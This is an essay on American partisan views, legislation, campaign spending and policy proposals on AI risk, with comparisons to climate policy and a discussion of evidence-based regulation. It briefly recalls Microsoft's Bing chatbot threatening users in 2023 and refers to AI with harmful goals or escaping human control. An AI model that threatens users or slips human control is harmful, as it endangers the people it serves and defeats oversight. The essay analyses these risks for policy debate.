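Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in mid-2025, but their levels of concern had been moving in opposite directions. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey from that June in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Democrats' concern had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while Republicans' had fallen by 9 points since 2023, from about 59%. Republicans had therefore lost a lead of about 13 points in two years, and if these trends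 continue, Democrats may become the more concerned party.

A later poll fits that reading. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two polls used different questions, so they do not prove that the partisan gap grew by 25 points in 15 months. Someone can worry about AI and still want it developed quickly, for example to stay ahead of China.

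In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). In a Politico poll that month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to the Politico poll were split over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Both polls followed prominent warnings about AI escaping control, so the figures may fall as news coverage fades.

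Majorities of both parties also want AI regulated, but the gap between them depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a May 2026 poll reported in Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The gap was widest, at 24 points, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey from February and March 2026 in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little". Republicans may have been less likely to agree because that question is partly about a Republican administration's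 record.

Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted it to do so, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A treaty would need support from both parties in the Senate, so this division could matter more than larger divisions on other questions.

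Trust has changed most. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026.

| Share with little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
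| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The change of president easily explains the first two rows, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party. It explains the result for companies less directly, but voters may now associate the industry with Trump. In the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also shifted towards Republicans. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. But Anthropic entered the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier gap to compare.

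Voters do not clearly trust either party more on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September 2026 put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, and AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, with another 29% seeing no difference or having no opinion. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party. Answers do split by party, though, when a question names politicians. The Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight issues they tested.

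AI was not the main concern for most voters in the November midterms. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Five weeks before the election, 71% had told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who support stricter AI safeguards. Climate policy has had the same problem for years, in that many people support it but few base their vote on it.

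### Four partisan triggers

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies how state legislators dealt with AI before the parties had settled positions on it. It identifies four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can set off existing party divisions: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which established policy area the debate falls into.

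They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and then followed the bills behind these laws:

| Law | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that scores defendants' risk before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews | Both parties in favour |
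| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that rely only on AI to choose interviewees report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their use of AI and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans split |

The Idaho bill shows how the definition of a problem can affect support for a solution. Supporters first presented the bill as a protection against racial bias, and opponents replied that the bias was speculative. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and argued only that the public should be able to see how it worked. After that, nobody voted against the bill. By this logic, the parties should be able to cooperate fairly easily on the danger that people lose control of AI, because it is new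 and neither party has a history with it. Partisan division becomes more likely when advocates tie AI to older disputes. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm.

The surveyed legislators disagreed more about policy tools than about the problem. Similar shares of both parties thought it better to start regulating AI at once, but 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild rules was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted the rules as a first step, and Republicans as a way to avoid anything stronger. The same could be true of voters. A Republican who wants "more regulation" may have in mind a label on AI-generated videos rather than a government licence to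 train a model. Many proposals for preventing a catastrophe, such as mandatory testing or an international treaty, are among the more demanding forms of regulation.

The participants in Colorado's debates changed between 2021 and 2022. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill, a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022 six academics spoke or wrote in favour of limiting facial recognition, the companies selling it had little lobbying experience, and its users disagreed among themselves. Some Republicans then voted for a stricter law than the one their party had rejected. Academic witnesses may be less persuasive on catastrophic risk, because AI experts disagree about it. AI developers have also become much better organised since 2022, as the researchers expected.

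Businesses can also push Republicans towards regulation. The bail bond industry's trade association helped draft the Idaho bill because the software could lead judges to release more defendants without bail. Today AI threatens many employees whose employers expect to profit from it, and employees are less likely than a trade association to influence Republican legislators in this way.

The last trigger is the policy area. Colorado's sponsors combined policing with schools, which kept the 2022 debate from becoming a familiar argument about crime. The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic had roughly the opposite effect, moving a disagreement about AI safeguards into defence, one of the most divided subjects in the survey. 65% of Democratic legislators but 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits.

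The study has serious limits. Fewer than 2% of the legislators invited took part, and with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could easily miss a party gap of 15 points, so its findings of division are more reliable than its findings of agreement. The researchers looked only at bills that became law, leaving out any that partisanship killed, and none of those bills dealt with catastrophic risk. With four triggers and so few laws, almost any vote can be explained afterwards. For example, Colorado's facial recognition law used a strong tool and still won Republican votes, which the researchers attributed to the other triggers. The list of triggers is more useful for spotting dangers in a debate than for predicting its outcome.

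### The fight over state laws

Congress has argued most about whether to pre-empt state AI laws, which means overriding them, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

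That vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had promoted the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican concerned about child safety, collapsed. The Senate's 95–0 vote on the terms of the Kyoto Protocol similarly hid disagreement. Still, the governors and Blackburn showed that many Republicans would oppose the AI industry when it threatened state powers or child protection laws.

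In November 2025, Republican leaders were again looking for a way to get the ban through Congress (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal money. But six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

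Pre-emption has Democratic supporters as well. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The issue was still unsettled at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has fought every federal attempt at pre-emption since the executive order, argued then that no president or agency can erase state laws.

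The Congress elected in November may force the parties to take clearer positions. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects members to propose "heavy-handed" regulation and Trump to veto all but light rules. The term "heavy-handed" is unsurprising from Cato, which opposes most regulation. A veto would show voters much more clearly than the 99–1 vote did where the parties stand.

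### Divisions inside each party

The political scientist Kyle Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that AI splits the leaders of both parties. The table lists some of the people he places on each side.

| | Favour AI and its industry | Critical of AI or the companies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Vice President JD Vance; White House adviser David Sacks; investor Marc Andreessen | Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn; former Trump strategist Steve Bannon |
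| Democrats | California governor Gavin Newsom; Representative Ritchie Torres; New York legislator Alex Bores | Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders; former competition regulator Lina Khan |

The critics in the two parties sound alike but want different things. For instance, Khan went to court to stop technology companies from buying competitors, while Hawley wants to change the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. Saunders also thinks Republicans who favour AI are better coordinated than their Democratic counterparts, because they share donors and have direct access to the White House.

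The classification does not measure views on safety very well. It lists Bores among the Democrats who favour AI, but he co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most capable models, and the industry's largest political network spent millions to keep him out of Congress.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

That network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. Both work through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for each party. *AI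 super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in 2026.

A single Democratic primary in New York City accounted for more than a quarter of that. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that voters had chosen between their positions. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reported that the two networks spent a total of $50.7 million on the primaries and calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

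Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most AI money spent on any competitive general election race, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either network lost. This is weak evidence that AI money hurt them, because it was a bad year for Republicans. The results were clearer in the referendums held the same day, when voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

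AI donors still fund candidates in both parties, which matters most for whether AI risk becomes a partisan issue. If one party became reliably friendlier to the industry, companies that want light regulation would have less reason to fund the other, and politicians in the other party would have less reason to listen to them.

### Is this like climate change in the 1990s?

Republican and Democratic voters held similar views on global warming until the late 1990s, then divided as party leaders did. The partisan gap over whether AI is moving too fast is about 25 points, already as wide as the gap in 2007 over whether warming had begun. This counts against the optimistic view that the parties are now where they were on climate in 1998. The comparison is rough, because whether warming has begun is a question of fact, while whether AI is moving too fast is a judgment.

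The partisan divide on AI has also reversed, unlike the one on climate. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2023, and more sceptical of government regulation until Trump returned to office. Much of the present divide could therefore reverse again under a Democratic president.

Politicians divided by party over climate change before voters did. Both parties are still divided internally over AI, but President Trump has taken a clear side. Rothschild describes his policy as "all-gas, no-brakes" and reports that Trump attacked so-called doomers online. Democrats talked about AI as an urgent problem but didn't agree on a plan. If Republican voters turned against climate science partly in reaction to Democrats, as some research suggests, a united Democratic campaign on AI risk could make Republicans less worried about it.

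### Will voters sort by party?

Political scientists disagree about how issues become partisan, and Saunders describes two accounts. In the first, leaders take positions and their voters follow. In the second, which Saunders has defended since the 1990s, voters already hold fairly consistent views and move to the party that matches them once leaders make the choice clear. Either process could produce a pro-AI party and an anti-AI party, but if the second account is right, politicians cannot simply choose which party takes which side.

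The argument that AI risk is becoming a partisan issue rests mainly on what has happened since 2024. Republicans' trust in AI companies has risen and Democrats' has fallen, Trump has rejected a slowdown, and the strongest proposed remedies involve government power or international agreements. Cues from party leaders can also divide voters more easily than in the 1990s, because the parties now disagree about so much else.

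However, Trump's opposition to strict AI rules has not yet persuaded most Republicans. In October 2026, almost two years after he won the presidency again, 61% of them still wanted more AI regulation. Support among all Americans had risen by six points since December 2025. Many complaints about AI also concern things people can see for themselves, such as a data centre near their home or a threat to their job, so people rely less on politicians to tell them what to think. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented growing concern about AI's environmental impact as common ground, although the environment is usually one of the most partisan issues in American politics.

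The parties now seem more likely to split over remedies than over whether AI is dangerous. Voters already divide by party on international coordination, and the Politico poll suggests that many who fear AI would still rather not fall behind China. This split would be milder than the one over climate, where many Republicans came to reject the idea that there was a problem. But it might worsen, because people who dislike a remedy can come to doubt the problem.

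Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- **The same questions, asked again.** If Pew repeats its 2025 question and finds Democrats 20 points more concerned than Republicans, the equality of that year was only a crossing point.
- **People who follow politics closely.** They divided most over climate change. If attentive Republicans and Democrats differ more about AI risk than inattentive ones do, voters are probably learning their positions from their parties.
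- **Votes on binding rules.** A close vote in Congress on mandatory safety tests would reveal more than the 99–1 vote. Large minorities on the "wrong" side in both parties would mean that AI still cuts across them.
- **A change of president.** If Democrats' trust in federal AI regulation recovers as soon as their own party takes office, the present gap is mostly about who governs.

Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same few thousand people every year and recording their party, news sources and views on AI, which nobody did for climate change in the 1990s. They could also run an experiment now, describing the same safety law to everyone but telling some that Trump supports it, some that leading Democrats do, and the rest nothing about its supporters.

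## If experts agreed about AI risk, would governments act in time?

Expert agreement would help, but it probably wouldn't be enough. Voters would have to believe the experts and care about the issue, legislators would have to pass a law, later governments would have to keep it, and other countries would have to cooperate. Climate policy suffered setbacks at each stage. AI policy faces many of the same obstacles, but it has some advantages that climate policy lacked. Governments have also already taken steps on AI without waiting for experts to agree.

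Suppose nearly all AI researchers agreed that advanced AI has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe unless developers slow down.

### Would voters care?

People who saw messages about the scientific consensus on climate change learned how many scientists agree, but their support for action hardly changed. A consensus on AI risk might change support even less, because most Americans already worry about AI and want more regulation. The obstacle is that, as with climate change, most voters care more about the economy, and a statement from experts would not necessarily change that.

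The public and the experts also worry about different things. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, cites an Anthropic survey in which job losses were the most common concern (64%) and rogue AI the least common (27%). The campaigner thinks the climate movement relied too long on graphs and fear, and recommends that AI safety advocates start with everyday concerns. That might win them attention, but Congress could pass a law on jobs or children's use of chatbots without reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

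A disaster might raise the issue's priority, but the campaigner doubts that would be enough. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to action in proportion to the problem. The essay adopts the philosopher Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change takes a crisis, a movement that challenges people in power, and ideas that are ready to use. On this view, AI safety lacks only the movement. The ozone hole is a partial counterexample. It helped prompt governments to tighten the rules within three years of learning its cause, without a mass movement, but a treaty was already in place.

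### Who would pay for caution?

Climate bills failed in Congress partly because the companies and unions that would have borne the costs were better organised than the people who would have benefited. Caution about AI would also benefit almost everyone a little, while a few large companies and their investors would pay for it. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg figure reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it overstates the companies' stake in AI.

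If the companies had already spent the whole $3 trillion and needed a return of 7% a year, a rule that left everything idle for a year would cost them roughly $210 billion. By comparison, the Waxman–Markey climate bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by an estimated $150 billion in total. The major proposals for AI rules would cost much less than $210 billion, because companies could keep selling their existing models. But investors are also betting on better models. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has described a potential market of $30 trillion.

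AI companies can also influence the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites researchers who compare them with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, because AI companies control data and computing power that researchers need, fund academic work and sponsor conferences.

The biggest difference from climate change is that leading AI developers are asking for rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes statements they made around 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control.

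Corporate support did not save Waxman–Markey, though, and the AI industry is divided too. Brockman had also been a major donor to Leading the Future, the political network that campaigns for light regulation. AI executives are not popular messengers either. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers were coming to see the executives as a political liability.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

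Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one.
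5. The government regulates the pace of frontier AI, for example by blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. He opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian countries would build powerful AI first. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

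David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that safety checks are a fixed cost that only large AI companies can absorb. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for instance, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a startup with $40 million would spend half.

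Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but Sacks doubts that an exemption would protect them for long. In October he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold reaches more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, training such a model would cost one thirty-second as much after ten years. Lawmakers could raise the threshold regularly, but that would leave out more of the smaller models, which VandeHei and Allen note also worry safety advocates, especially when people can download and modify them.

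The rules could still be good even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Karpf's objection to Amodei's earlier proposals in September is harder to dismiss. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the company winning that competition should decide how it slows down. The November plan partly addresses this objection by giving the final decisions to government, though Anthropic could still influence the details.

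Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harm. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

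Sacks also told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. Anthropic has slowed a little, delaying the main training of its next model by six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also estimated that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that even a compulsory wait would gain little time.

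### What have governments done without agreement?

| Measure in 2026 | Main content | How binding is it? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June | Companies give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary; the order disclaims any licensing requirement |
| US export controls, 12 June | The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July | Legally binding, but at officials' discretion |
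| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies accept internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary, with deadlines but no legal penalties |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies support outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary, with no deadlines or common risk limits |

Only the export controls legally compelled a company to do anything. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the June measures amount to a licensing system in practice. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The request was nominally voluntary, but it was hard to refuse after officials had taken a competitor's best products off the market for 19 days.

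The episode shows that the US government can restrict AI very quickly by treating it as a matter of national security. Climate policy had no comparable shortcut. But outsiders cannot easily judge decisions made this way. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works. By contrast, the EPA had to publish its reasons for regulating greenhouse gases, answer comments and defend the rules in court.

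Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the White House accord as leaving room for later legislation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These deadlines will make it clear which companies have complied, but a company that misses them risks only embarrassment.

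The Paris Call is weaker still. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The administration's proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Stanton (2026) suggests in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could pass a bill. They would still need 60 votes to end a Senate filibuster and two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

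### Would the rules last?

American climate rules changed with each new president, and AI policy has already done so once. President Joe Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The measures of 2026 are just as easy to undo, because a president can cancel an executive order and a company can abandon a promise. A law would be harder to remove, but it would need defenders. Auditors and evaluators would have a financial interest in keeping it, but a much smaller one than the developers it restricted would have in removing it.

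AI rules may not need to last as long as climate rules, which have to influence investments in power plants that run for 30 years. If the most dangerous period for AI is the next several years, a law that survived two presidential terms could cover most of it. But even a short gap in the rules could allow permanent damage, because if a company let people download a dangerous model during that gap, no later government could recall every copy.

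Speed is a bigger problem. After the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling on greenhouse gases, EPA took about three years to issue its first standards for cars. In three years, the length of certain software tasks AI can complete would grow more than thirtyfold, even at the slowest rate the UN's AI panel cites. A law that specified tests could be out of date before any company had to pass them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would therefore let an agency lengthen the waiting period without a new vote in Congress.

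### Could one country act alone?

Opponents of emissions cuts often pointed to free-riding, as the US Senate did in 1997 when it refused to accept limits that China would not face. Opponents of AI rules similarly argue that Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the United States slows down. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) warns AI negotiators not to repeat the mistake of the Kyoto negotiators, who agreed to terms that American politicians would not ratify. Perlo also points out that national security makes the rivalry over AI fiercer than the one over emissions.

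The incentives differ because most of the damage from a tonne of American CO2 occurs abroad, whereas an American company that lost control of its AI could kill Americans. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones shows how much a country might spend to protect its own people. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head.

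This argument doesn't require experts to agree that the risk is high. Even if the risk is only 0.12%, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought, removing it would be worth $12,000 per American by Jones's method. Over the roughly 75 years to 2100, that is $160 per person a year, or about $54 billion a year for the whole population. The calculation counts only deaths and assumes the money would remove the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do.

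Rivalry complicates this, because slowing down can create a second risk. In simplified form,

gain per person = $10 million × (r − d).

Here r is how much slowing down reduces each person's chance of being killed by domestic AI, and d is how much it raises their chance of dying because a rival gets ahead. If r is 1 percentage point and d is 0.4 percentage points, each person gains $60,000. If d is larger than r, slowing down alone makes the country less safe.

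Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and wants to protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he believes the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, and if negotiations failed, he would resume it as slowly as competition allowed.

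As with CFCs, negotiators would need to restrain only a few producers. *Notes from the other existential risk* also warns against writing China off. China refused binding climate targets for years but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. However, China could make money from solar panels, and it may not profit in the same way from limiting its own AI. A secret training run would also be harder to detect than a coal plant. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

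### How good is the comparison with climate change?

Writers have been comparing climate change and AI risk for several years. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Jonathan Wiener and Arden Rowell look to climate policy for lessons. The Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, published an essay in 2026 that contrasts forty years of climate institutions with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes.

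One argument for acting before experts agree is that extreme outcomes can justify strong policy even if they are unlikely. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change, and a 2026 article in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, applies it to AI. The argument depends on how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. If the outcome becomes a quarter as likely each time the damage doubles, each doubling adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the worst cases add very little. But if it becomes only half as likely, each doubling adds the same amount, so very unlikely disasters can make up most of the expected loss.

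Someone still has to estimate those probabilities. Climate economists can base them on a measured range for climate sensitivity, but AI researchers have nothing equivalent. The argument is a good reason not to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety, but it cannot determine how much to spend.

In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle in both cases. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that roughly 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger of AI with harmful goals. Lifland is far less optimistic about solving the technical problem soon. If he is right, the comparison fails at an important point, because governments have long known that cutting emissions to net zero would stop warming, but no one can yet specify what would make superintelligent AI safe.

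The comparison also leaves out much of what people would give up by slowing AI. The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* called the cost of AI safety trivial next to the trillions needed to rebuild the energy system. That is reasonable for testing and audits, but a long slowdown could also delay medical advances. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The 2023 essay also advised campaigners to "play the long game" because the most serious risks were some way off. That advice now looks dated because AI has advanced so much since then.

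### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence of harm before governments impose demanding rules. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting this standard too high can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence.

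Casper and colleagues give several reasons why evidence of AI risk may be incomplete. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that industries have often asked for more research to delay regulation. They compare a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI with a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer, who called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

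The resemblance proves little by itself, because the same argument can be wrong about one risk and right about another. Singer was partly right about the uncertainty, since the IPCC said that year that the warming so far could be largely natural, but he was wrong to treat that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules cover how developers work, including what they must document and report, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 policies of this kind, such as registering frontier models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February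 2025, the European Union had nine of them in full and five in part, while the United States had only one, a government AI safety institute.

The main argument against acting early is that the rules may be wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence without past data, so policymakers should not act on such estimates. A rule based on a mistaken forecast could protect large companies from competition or direct attention to the wrong danger. Casper and colleagues answer that reporting costs little and that leading developers have already promised to do much of it. This only partly answers Sacks's objection, because reporting may still be expensive for a startup even if it isn't for Anthropic.

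The American ban on CFC sprays looked mistaken in the early 1980s, when scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss, but by 1988 it looked right again. The ban had cost little, so it would have done little harm even if it had been a mistake. Mandatory reporting on AI would likewise do less harm than a long pause if it turned out to be unnecessary.

California has moved towards this position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, accepted predictions and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. Later that year, the state required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

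The first three parts of Amodei's plan are mainly process rules, while the waiting period and the power to block models are substantive. By Casper and colleagues' reasoning, Congress could pass the first three now and use what the evaluators learn to decide on the other two. But AI could change a great deal in the year or more this might take.
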